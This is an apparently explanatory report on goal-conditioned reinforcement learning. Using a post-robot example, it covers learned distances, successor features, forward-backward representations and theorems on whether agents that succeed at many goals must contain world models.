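Suppose the robot has mastered only trips of one move. In the open building there are 80 of these, such as "from 13 to 18, go south". Each is a line of the planner's map read the other way round, since the map records that going south from 13 leads to 18. The other 20 lines of the map are the moves into outer walls. Mastering every short trip therefore already gives the robot all the useful information in the map. (Whether success at many goals always requires a world model is the subject of a theorem discussed later.)

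If we set all the longer distances to infinity and apply the correction with the arrow to every pair of rooms, the distances are right after one round for every trip of up to two moves. They are right for up to four moves after the second round and up to eight, the longest trip in the building, after the third. This is the same doubling as in the proof. Myers and colleagues note that the procedure is very similar to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method of finding shortest routes.

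For a table, then, the planning has happened in advance and the distances store its results, which can become outdated. The wall with one gap changes eight lines of the planner's map but 192 of the 625 distances, and the robot has to correct all 192 before it can rely on the distances again. Like the 625-line table, the distances have no input for a request to avoid a room.

A quasimetric network is a less clear case, because nobody runs the correction on it. Its structure guarantees the triangle inequality for every set of three situations, even before training. When training shortens one distance estimate, the guarantee can force other estimates down too, including some for pairs that weren't in the training data. Lowering those estimates is part of what a search would do, and here it happens during training. The triangle inequality doesn't by itself make the distances add up move by move,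 so the network has to learn that from training.

A network that takes the goal as an input cannot be small, fast and exact for every family of problems, because Jonsson and Bäckström's limit on small, fast plans applies to it too.

Myers and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard model-free method from 1992, already achieves horizon generalisation when it learns a table, so quasimetric networks are not the only way to get it. Q-learning updates the value of each action from the value of the situation that follows, so information about a goal spreads backwards, one move at a time, to distant situations. The open question is how much of this a network can do from limited experience.

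### Tests on new pairings

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that deeper networks did better on goals further away than those in training. They trained the simulated ant in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most three units apart, then tested it on goals up to about six units away. Networks with four layers reached only the easiest goal, four units from the start, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest. In a related maze, where the ant first has to move away from the goal, the four-layer network appeared to estimate distance in a straight line through the wall, whereas the 64-layer network's estimates followed the corridor.

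A deep network still needed good data. When Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on the same records of exploration, both performed about equally badly if a shallow network had done the exploring. This agrees with the condition that the agent must master short trips everywhere, because a deep network can't combine trips that are missing from its data.

Moving objects is harder than moving through a maze, because the situation includes the objects' positions. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) used a grid in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down. The agent was trained to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do with two of the familiar transfers in a row. A network trained with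 a form of Q-learning did this almost perfectly with one box, but never succeeded with four.

The agent had seen the starting and final arrangements before, but often not the ones in between. If it carried one box to the far quarter while the others were still on the way, it created an arrangement that never occurred in training. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the arrangements in between were new as well as the pairing of start and goal.

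In a second test, the agent could complete the task using only familiar arrangements. In training, one of the three boxes always started in place, but in the test the agent had to move all three. Most methods did nearly as well as in training, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap. A quasimetric network did worse than one using ordinary distance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think this is because every trip in their grid is as long as the return trip, so the network's ability to treat the two directions differently was an unnecessary complication. The result suggests a quasimetric is not always the best way to combine short trips, even when the theorem's conditions are nearly met.

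Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. They trained policies on recorded behaviour with hindsight relabelling, varying how far ahead the relabelled goals lay. In the test, a perfect planner gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so it never had to aim for a distant one. Policies that imitated the recordings still did much worse if they had trained on distant goals. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

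Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much a goal reveals about the next action. Suppose a robot arm has to put three cubes in their places. It can do so in six orders, so knowing the final arrangement doesn't determine which cube to pick up first. A network trained on many such goals learns to rely more on the current situation and less on the goal. It does this even when the goal is one step away and determines the next action. The researchers measured this by changing the inputs slightly, and found that training on more distant goals made the actions depend less on the goal at every distance.

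To address this, they first trained a policy on short trips, then trained the long-distance policy to respond to changes in the situation as the short-trip policy did. This raised success from 4 to 30 per cent on tasks with three cubes, but success with four cubes was only 3 per cent. How useful a quasimetric was also depended heavily on the task. In a large maze, a quasimetric method reached 86 per cent of the goals and the new method 83. When the task was to move a single cube, the quasimetric method reached 5 per cent and the new method 86.

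### Tests on new places

Reaching goals in places outside the training range requires a further assumption about how those places resemble the familiar ones. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds in the assumption that a task stays the same when the whole scene rotates. The researchers trained robots on goals in one quarter of the workspace and tested them on all of it. The robots succeeded less often than when trained on the whole workspace, but the network with the built-in symmetry did better than one without it. This works only if the other quarters are rotated copies of the first, so a wall in one of them could make it fail.

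Other methods learn the resemblance from data. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes goals by learned travel times instead of appearance, which improved performance and generalisation across 20 tasks in simulated walking and object handling. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) learns how actions change as the situation and goal change between demonstrations, then applies that relation to goals outside the demonstrated range. It did substantially better than competing methods on such goals in five simulated tasks and two with real robots. So far it needs a compact description of the goal, such as a few numbers, rather than an image or a sentence.

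*Act2Goal* (2025) is a goal-conditioned policy that takes a picture as the goal and contains a world model. The world model generates a series of images leading from the current view to the goal, and a second component turns these into movements. The system can handle objects, surroundings and goals that were not in its training data.

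## Can policies learned for old goals be recombined for a new one?

A goal-conditioned policy can take the post robot to any room, but many goals involve a trade-off instead of a destination. The robot may have to collect as many letters as it can while keeping its muddy wheels off the carpet, and the importance of the carpet may vary from day to day. Suppose it has learned one policy for collecting letters and another for avoiding carpet. If it stored only a list of moves for each, it can follow either list but can't tell which moves would suit the new goal. If it also stored how many letters each policy collects and how much carpet it crosses, it can calculate the value of both policies for any weighting of letters against carpet.

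### Successor features

The method describes what happens at each step with a few numbers, which researchers call features and write as φ. Here the features are the number of letters the robot collects and the number of carpeted rooms it enters. A goal is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward for a step is

r = φ · w.

If a letter is worth 1 and a carpeted room is worth −2, then w = (1, −2), and a step with three letters and one carpeted room has a reward of 3 − 2 = 1.

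Successor features are stored predictions of how much of each feature the agent will meet if it takes action a in situation s and then follows a certain policy. They are written ψ(s, a), and γ makes later steps count for less, as it does for values. Every reward is a weighted sum with the same weights, so the total is too:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

When the goal changes, the agent replaces w and keeps ψ. It can learn ψ by trial and error, just as it would learn values, because the prediction for an action equals the features encountered now plus γ times the prediction for the policy's next action.

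*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) builds on Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts future visits to each situation. One of its examples is an animal that wants food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty. Only the weights it gives to food and water change, so an animal with such predictions could pass an outcome devaluation test.

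### A round with three junctions

For example, a robot might collect letters on a round with three junctions. At junction 1, a left turn takes it along the main corridor to junction 3, past 4 letters and through 3 carpeted rooms. A right turn takes it to junction 2, with no letters or carpet on the way. At junction 2, a left turn leads back into the main corridor, with 3 letters and 3 carpeted rooms before junction 3. A right turn leads to junction 3 through a back passage with 1 letter and no carpet. After junction 3, the final stretch has 4 letters and 1 carpeted room if the robot turns left, or 1 letter and no carpet if it turns right.

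The robot learned policy A when only letters counted, with weights (1, 0), and A turns left everywhere. It learned policy B when only carpet counted, with weights (0, −1), and B turns right everywhere. It has never trained on the new weights, (1, −2). The round always ends, so γ can be 1.

The table shows how many letters and carpeted rooms the robot predicts for each turn, from that junction to the end, and their value under the new weights.

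| Junction and turn | If it then follows A | Worth | If it then follows B | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | (8, 4) | 0 | (5, 3) | −1 |
| 1, right | (7, 4) | −1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2, left | (7, 4) | −1 | (4, 3) | −2 |
| 2, right | (5, 1) | 3 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 3, left | (4, 1) | 2 | (4, 1) | 2 |
| 3, right | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

At each junction, the robot takes the turn with the highest number in either "worth" column. It turns right at junction 1 because of the prediction for policy B, right at junction 2 because of the prediction for policy A, and left at junction 3. It collects 5 letters and crosses 1 carpeted room, which is worth 3. Policy A alone would have scored 0 and policy B alone 2, and neither would have taken this route.

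A lookup-table version of policy A stores only "left" for junction 1. A model-free learner that stores values has the number 8, the letters it expects to collect. Neither entry includes the four carpeted rooms on the way, so neither can be adjusted when carpet starts to matter. The pair (8, 4) includes both counts, so subtracting 2 for each carpeted room gives the new value, 8 − 2 × 4 = 0. The stored prediction of consequences therefore carries over from the old goals to the new one, and a bare situation-action rule has no such prediction. The robot is a planner of the simplest kind, like the rat that looks up which food each lever brings.

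### At least as good as every stored policy

Barreto and colleagues call this way of choosing generalised policy improvement. In each situation, the agent takes the action that looks best under any stored policy:

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value, under the new goal, of taking action a and then following stored policy i. They proved that if these values are exact, the agent does at least as well as every stored policy, whichever situation it starts from.

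The robot's round shows why. At junction 1 its best prediction is 2, which it could secure by turning right and then following B. When it reaches junction 2, it can still follow B, so its best prediction can't have fallen, and switching to A raises it to 3. At every step of any task, the agent can likewise keep following the policy behind its last prediction, so the total it can expect never drops below its first prediction, which was at least as high as the value of any stored policy. The argument also holds for tasks that go on forever, because discounting makes rewards in the distant future too small to matter.

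But the agent may still miss the best policy. If the penalty for a carpeted room is 1.25 instead of 2, turning left at junction 1 and then following A is worth 3, while turning right is worth 2 under either policy, so the robot turns left. Turning right twice and then left would have been worth 3.75, but the robot has no prediction for that route because, after a first right turn, A would go left at junction 2 and B would go right at junction 3. A planner with a map of the corridors would find that route.

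Learned values are rarely exact. If each is off by at most ε, the guaranteed return falls by 2ε/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.95, errors of 0.1 can lower it by up to 4 points. Barreto and colleagues point out that a single overestimate can do harm, because the agent acts on the highest prediction.

A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the stored policies are each optimal for their own weights, the shortfall is at most

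2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · d + ε),

where d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent has trained on, and φ_max is the largest size of the features. An agent should therefore do well on a goal that resembles an old one, and a large enough library of policies gives a guarantee for every set of weights in a range. The library grows quickly with the number of features, though. A grid of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 has 21 values per feature, which means 441 policies for two features and about 17 trillion for ten.

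### When the stored predictions no longer fit

Suppose the robot should stay away from a meeting in one of the rooms along its round. The prediction (5, 1) covers letters and carpet but not passing the meeting, so no choice of weights can express the new goal. The robot would have to learn to predict this new feature for every stored policy, even though the policies haven't changed.

One precaution is to use every room as a feature, as in Dayan's successor representation. In the building of 25 rooms, the robot would store, for each room and move, how often it expects to visit each of the 25 rooms. That takes 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 numbers for one policy, compared with 100 entries for the planner's map. In return, the robot can accept a request to avoid room 13, which the 625-line table had no input for. If it is in room 8 with a letter for room 25 and its stored policy goes south first, the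 predictions show that going south leads through room 13, but going east first and then following the same policy doesn't, so the robot goes east.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to rewards that the features can't express. For these rewards, the shortfall can also grow with the distance between the true reward and the closest reward the features can express. They describe this as graceful degradation, but the distance is again multiplied by 2/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, a missing penalty of 1 point allows a shortfall of up to 20 points, more than any route through the three junctions could earn.

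They also proposed using the rewards of old tasks as the features. Each stored number is then an ordinary value, such as how much reward the carpet-avoiding policy would earn if letters were the goal. Nobody has to design features, but the agent can express a new goal exactly only if its reward is a weighted sum of the old ones.

A change in the world causes a different failure. If someone locks the back passage, the weights (1, −2) still describe the goal, but the predictions for turning right at junctions 1 and 2 are wrong. The robot turns right at junction 1 because the predicted reward is 2, but at junction 2 it can only go left. It ends up with 7 letters and 4 carpeted rooms, worth −1, whereas turning left at the start would have given 0. A map would need correcting only at the locked passage, but the successor features need correcting separately for each stored policy, wherever its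 route went through that passage. Barreto and colleagues state that their method assumes the rewards change between tasks but the results of actions stay the same.

### The first experiments

In the main 2016 experiment, a simulated agent moved through four rooms containing 12 objects of three kinds. It had to reach a goal region and could pick up objects on the way. Every 20,000 moves, the experimenters drew a new value between −1 and 1 for each kind of object, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. They ran 250 tasks in a row and told the agent when each new one started.

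Over the whole series, agents with successor features collected more than twice as much reward per task as agents that reused old policies without such predictions. The latter collected about twice as much as agents that used ordinary Q-learning and started again for each task. Some of the agents with successor features received the correct features, which identified the three kinds of object and the goal. Others learned features from the first 20 tasks and reached good performance even sooner. All the agents kept learning during each task, so the totals reflect both how well they started and how quickly they adapted.

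The second experiment tested goals that the agent had never practised. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. As it learned each of the four, it also got better at reaching the other eight. This was possible because its features were its distances from all 12 targets. The eight test goals gave these features new weights, but the arm had been learning to predict the features themselves throughout training.

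In 2018, Barreto and colleagues repeated the object-collecting task in a three-dimensional world that the agent saw in first-person images. The agent performed well on unseen tasks almost immediately.

### One model for every reward

Successor features still require someone to choose which features to predict and which policies to store. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed forward-backward representations to avoid both choices.

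They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the discounted number of times a policy will visit situation s′ after taking action a in s. It gives the policy's value under any reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over all situations s′. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls the successor measure a sufficient statistic for all tasks at once, which means that valuing the policy requires no further information about the world.

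A list of all these visits would be far too long for most tasks, so two neural networks approximate it:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′).

The forward network F summarises where an action leads, and the backward network B summarises how a situation can be reached. Both produce lists of d numbers. The factor ρ(s′) is how common the situation s′ is in the training data. The remaining input, z, is also a list of d numbers and represents both a task and the policy for it.

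Training uses records of movements that contain no rewards. For each of many randomly drawn values of z, the program adjusts the networks so that the predicted visits are consistent from one step to the next, and adjusts the policy to take the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

When someone supplies a reward, the program averages B(s) · r(s) over the situations in the data and uses the result as z. Substituting the approximation of M into the formula for Q shows why:

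Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z.

The policy for this z already takes the action with the largest F · z, so it takes the action with the highest value under the new reward. If the approximation is exact for every z, the policy is optimal. This guarantee is stronger than that of generalised policy improvement, which is only to do at least as well as the policies in its library.

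Such systems are called behavioural foundation models. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as meant to provide a near-optimal policy for a wide class of rewards, without further learning or planning once the reward is given. Some use successor features with learned features, and others use forward-backward representations. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), successor features limit a model to rewards built from those features, whereas forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward.

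### How much fits into the model?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of combinations of situation and action, which is 100 in the building. A reward that depends on the room and the move is also a list of 100 numbers, so an exact z does not compress it. With a smaller d, the errors in the predicted values are arbitrarily large for some rewards. A robot whose position can vary continuously would need an infinite d.

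Training is also difficult because F has to predict where the policy goes, but the policy depends on F, so each keeps changing as the other adapts. Zheng and colleagues trained a forward-backward model in a world of three situations and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, its predictions of visits were still off by about 0.04.

They then removed the circularity. Their one-step version predicts visits only for the behaviour that produced the training data, then chooses the action with the best predicted total under the new reward, which amounts to a single round of policy improvement. In the three-situation world, its errors fell to one ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps. Although its guarantee is weaker, it also did better than the original in eight of ten sets of simulated control tasks, with an average gain of 24 per cent. However,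 in moving a single cube, the two versions scored only 3 and 2, while a method that learns distances between situations scored 30.

Training can also reduce the range of rewards that a model with learned features can express. Jajoo and colleagues trained features by predicting the next situation and found that the features of different situations became more and more alike, which limits the rewards a model can express. They added a penalty that kept the features distinct. The resulting policies were competitive with those of more complicated methods, though results varied widely between tasks. A simulated four-legged robot scored 733 at jumping with the new method and 567 with a forward-backward model, but a two-legged one scored 493 at flipping with the new method and 977 with the forward-backward model.

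Even an exact forward-backward model covers only goals that a reward can express. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give the example of an agent that has one situation and two actions and should use both actions equally often. Whatever the rewards, the agent can earn at least as much by always choosing one action as by mixing them, so the model may return a policy that never mixes. Their version trains policies with different amounts of randomness and searches among them for one that suits the goal.

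### Working out the task from examples

A user may not be able to give the model a formula for the reward. In the usual procedure, the model instead receives situations from its training data, each labelled with a reward, and has to infer z from them. It typically uses least squares, which picks the z that minimises the average of

(φ(s) · z − r(s))²

over the labelled situations. This works if the features can reproduce the rewards exactly. Otherwise the model has to accept some errors, and it may accept them in the wrong places.

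A case with one feature shows how. Suppose there are 99 examples from corridors, where the feature is 2 and the reward is 0.1, and one from the mail room, where the feature is 1 and the reward is 1. Least squares gives

z = (99 × 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / (99 × 2² + 1²) ≈ 0.05.

The inferred reward is then about 0.10 in the corridors and 0.05 in the mail room, so the robot stays in the corridors. With z = −1, the inferred rewards would be −2 and −1, so the robot would go to the mail room, even though these values are much further from the labels.

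Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this by starting from the least-squares answer and adjusting z to rank high-reward situations above low-reward ones. A penalty keeps the inferred rewards close to the original estimates. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the trained networks unchanged. They tested the method on nine kinds of simulated task, including guiding an ant-like robot through mazes and moving cubes with an arm. The average success rate rose from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent for a forward-backward model and from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent for another model, TD-JEPA. Because only z had changed, much of TD-JEPA's earlier failure must have come from choosing the wrong policy when a better one was already available.

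On one of the mazes, they also varied the number of features in a model called HILP, while keeping the number of labelled examples fixed.

| Number of features | Success with least squares (%) | Success after adjustment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 87.5 |
| 200 | 25.3 | 82.1 |
| 500 | 9.2 | 79.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 82.7 |

With least squares, adding features mostly made a model worse at finding the right policy, even though more features should let it represent more rewards. Across all nine kinds of task, HILP succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time with least squares and 39.1 per cent after the adjustment. A goal-conditioned policy that used the same features but was given the goal directly succeeded 37.7 per cent of the time. Inferring the goal from rewards therefore need not lower the success rate much on average, though the goal-conditioned policy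 was still better at some tasks with objects.

The labelled situations may also come mostly from the wrong part of the world. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) trained a forward-backward model in a ring-shaped world where most of the data lay near the inner edge. They gave it rewards arranged in shapes such as a cross. The inferred rewards were blurred and followed the dense data instead of the shape. The model could represent the shapes, because a different way of choosing z recovered them. This method searches for the z whose policy would earn the most, and weights each labelled situation according to how often that policy would visit it.

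On 16 standard control tasks, this raised the average score from 592.5 to 627.2. The advantage may not extend to harder tasks. When Tu and colleagues ran the method on their mazes and cubes, it succeeded 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 40.8 per cent for least squares.

Sometimes a robot has no labelled examples to start from. For example, if the reward is a user's reaction to what the robot does, the robot has to act before it can find out what the user wants. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses the model's own policies to try out behaviour that will reveal most about the reward. The robot has to learn about the goal as it acts, but it can still use its stored predictions of where its actions lead.

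The accuracy of those predictions depends on the training data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward models overvalue actions that are missing from their training data. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the records of an agent in a maze, then asked for policies to reach two different places. The standard model overvalued leftward moves and reached neither place, while a version that lowered the predicted value of actions missing from the data reached both.

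## Does success at many goals require a model of the world?

Successor features and learned distances let a robot serve new goals because they store information about where its actions lead. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent agents don't need such stored knowledge, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep sensing it and reacting. The insect that follows a smell through a gap in a wall works this way.

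Systems that choose actions without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks, which seems to support Brooks, though their policies may still contain a model implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains a world model, in the sense that an observer can work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each situation.

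### Goals with several steps

The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of situations, where the agent always sees which situation it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any situation to any other. The probability P that a given action leads from one situation to another doesn't change over time. The post robot's building of 25 rooms meets these conditions, but its moves always work. Suppose instead that room 13 has a polished floor, so a move south from there takes the robot to room 18 with probability 0.7, and otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is.

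The simplest goal is to bring about a certain situation or action now, at the next step or at any time in the future. A longer goal is a sequence of n such goals, called sub-goals, and n is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which counts as success. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs on a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

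The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy that can also take its history into account. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. The same δ must hold for every goal up to depth n.

Given only the policy of such an agent, an observer can calculate an estimate of every P. The error of each estimate is at most

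√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 501 is at most 0.1. If the result of every move is certain, P is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero, so the policy reveals the map exactly. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, the limit at depth 51 is 0.021, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about such events.

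### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof relies on goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose the robot has to try going south from room 13 ten times. It succeeds if it does either of the following:

- It makes its first move north, and then at most k of the ten attempts take it to room 18.
- It makes its first move east, and then more than k of them do.

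The first move commits the robot to one alternative. After that, it only has to keep returning to room 13 for the next attempt, with no time limit. The best robot therefore starts with the move for the more likely alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | East |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | East |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | North |
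| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | North |

The robot switches from east to north at k = 7, so an observer estimates P as 7/10. The observer needs only the first move for each k and never has to watch an attempt.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, it must succeed at least half as often as the best robot. It could choose the wrong first move at k = 6, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and also at k = 7. At k = 5 and k = 8, the wrong alternative is too unlikely to meet that requirement. The switch therefore comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. With more attempts, the proportion of successes varies less, so the estimate becomes more precise.

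Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for going south from room 13 and one for where the robot ends up. The first move adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21 and 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small part of the possible goals, namely one series of these choices for each probability.

### The experiment

The researchers tested the method in a randomly generated world of 20 situations and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from records of random movement that were 500 to 10,000 steps long. For each length, the researchers trained ten agents on different records.

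They used a simpler kind of choice, between n successes in a row and k failures in a row. On the polished floor, ten successes in a row have a probability of about 0.028. Two failures in a row have a probability of 0.09 and three have a probability of 0.027, so the best robot bets on failures when k = 2 and on successes when k = 3. The observer takes the midpoint, k = 2.5, and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, which gives P ≈ 0.72.

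The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Beyond depth 50, deeper goals hardly reduce the error, probably because the agents' knowledge was imperfect. The agents were planners that had estimated the probabilities from limited experience, and deeper goals can reveal those estimates more precisely but can't correct them. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs.

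They also measured the greatest depth each agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 0.04. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem predicts.

The method worked even though the agents broke the theorem's assumptions. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version that requires only a low average failure rate, but its guarantee is weaker. For any δ below 1, the error in the original theorem shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper, whereas Nayebi's limit on the average error never falls below the average failure rate.

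The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. Because the agents were built as planners, it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### Goals that need no model

An agent that cares only about its next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If the robot in room 13 wants to be in room 18 one step later, and south is the move most likely to get it there, it should go south whether that move works seven times in ten or once in a hundred.

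Richens and colleagues made this precise in a second theorem. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal about its next step, its policy doesn't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. To prove this, they considered a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, so the agent's policy can't rule out any value of that probability.

Neither theorem covers goals like "reach room 25 eventually", which have a single sub-goal and no deadline. Such goals don't require a model, because a robot that moves at random eventually reaches all 25 rooms. The number of goals therefore matters less than whether they require the agent to compare uncertain courses of action.

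A policy for a single goal still carries some information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much. They considered an observer who initially regards every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy earns the most reward. With n situations and m actions, the observer gains exactly

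n log₂ m

bits. For the post robot this is 25 × 2 = 50 bits, the same as the space needed to store one of four moves for each room.

In the proof, swapping the effects of two moves from a room turns a world where one is best into a world where the other is best. Each of the 4²⁵ possible tables is therefore the best one in an equal share of worlds, and knowing each stored move rules out three quarters of the worlds that remain. The whole table thus gives 50 bits of information about the world, which is very little compared with the 25 × 4 × 24 = 2,400 probabilities needed to describe it fully.

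The result also holds when only the next step's reward counts, as long as the agent could start in any room. This is consistent with the second theorem, because the 50 bits are about which move is best in each room and don't limit any single probability.

### A table can contain a model without using it

The observer in the proof looks only at the first action the policy gives for each goal, not at whether the agent planned that action or looked it up. A lookup table with the right action for every such goal therefore also contains the model. For the polished floor, the table would encode 0.7 by listing "east" for k = 0 to 6 and "north" for k = 7 to 10.

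This is an inefficient way to store a model. The building has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 combinations of room, move and next room. With ten attempts for each, and k running from 0 to 9, the table needs 25,000 lines just for the first moves. A table that covered every goal of that depth would be far larger, because each extra room in an instruction multiplies the number of lines by 25.

The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish tables from planners. It shows that whatever filled in the table had the information, unless the entries were lucky guesses. The table's maker could have measured the floor and calculated the entries, or a learner could have played each bet many times and kept the first move that won more often. The learner's finished table would contain a probability that the learner never estimated.

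Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The difference matters when someone makes a request that the table has no line for, such as avoiding room 13. An engineer could recover the map already contained in the table and add a planner that uses it to find a route.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use "world model" in many ways, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. As this report uses the terms, a table can contain a world model and still be model-free, because it looks up stored actions and computes no predictions. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts "glorified look-up tables", which never change once in use, with agents that model their environment and adapt. The theorem implies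 that the two could contain the same information and differ only in what they can do with it. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it computes with its model.

### Are these natural goals?

Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals "feels unnatural". They point out that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, so it is less surprising that successful agents contain those probabilities. They counted the bits in a single policy because they also see a need for results about agents that pursue one ordinary reward and know only part of their world.

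Santiago Cifuentes notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that almost none of the behaviour requires knowledge of the world. Only the robot's choice of first move depends on P. After that, it can wander at random until it happens to return to room 13, because it has no deadline. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less.

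The robot also has to make that choice before it has tried the polished floor. If it could first go south twenty times and count how often it slipped, it could consult the world, as Brooks recommended, and would need no stored probability. The theorem therefore counts against Brooks only where an agent must choose before it can test the outcome. Richens and colleagues argue that such situations occur in nature, for example when an animal would risk death by trying repeatedly.

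Either-or choices can also arise in ordinary tasks. Richens and colleagues' maintenance robot, for example, has to judge whether it is more likely to repair the machine or to find an engineer. But one good decision of this kind shows only which plan is more likely to work. Estimating a probability takes a graded series of choices, which everyday tasks seldom provide. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough to prove the result, but leave identifying them to future work.

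Random choice creates a further exception. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose its first move and does everything else perfectly. One alternative always comes true, so the robot succeeds half the time, whatever k is. Even the best robot can't do better than succeed every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the floor. The original theorem avoids this problem by excluding agents that choose at random. Cifuentes extended it to include them, but only for failure rates below 0.5.

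Cifuentes also showed that a narrower range of goals is enough if the agent never chooses at random and its failure rate is below 0.5. These goals are choices between a run of successes and a run of failures, like those in the experiment. With them, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

### When the agent can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole situation. Cifuentes proved that the extended version still holds when the agent sees only part of it, or even when every situation looks the same. In that last case, a robot could never tell whether it was in room 13, but it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, because the goals refer to the actual rooms. It moves at random and needs to know only which alternative to bet on. If the goals referred to what the robot sees, and everything looked the same,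 the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the building.

Nayebi avoids this oddity by having the agent bet on whether it will observe a certain event if it carries out a certain series of actions. Suppose two histories have led to the same view, but the event is likely after one and unlikely after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so it will often lose in one of them. If the agent rarely makes such mistakes, its memory must differ between the two histories.

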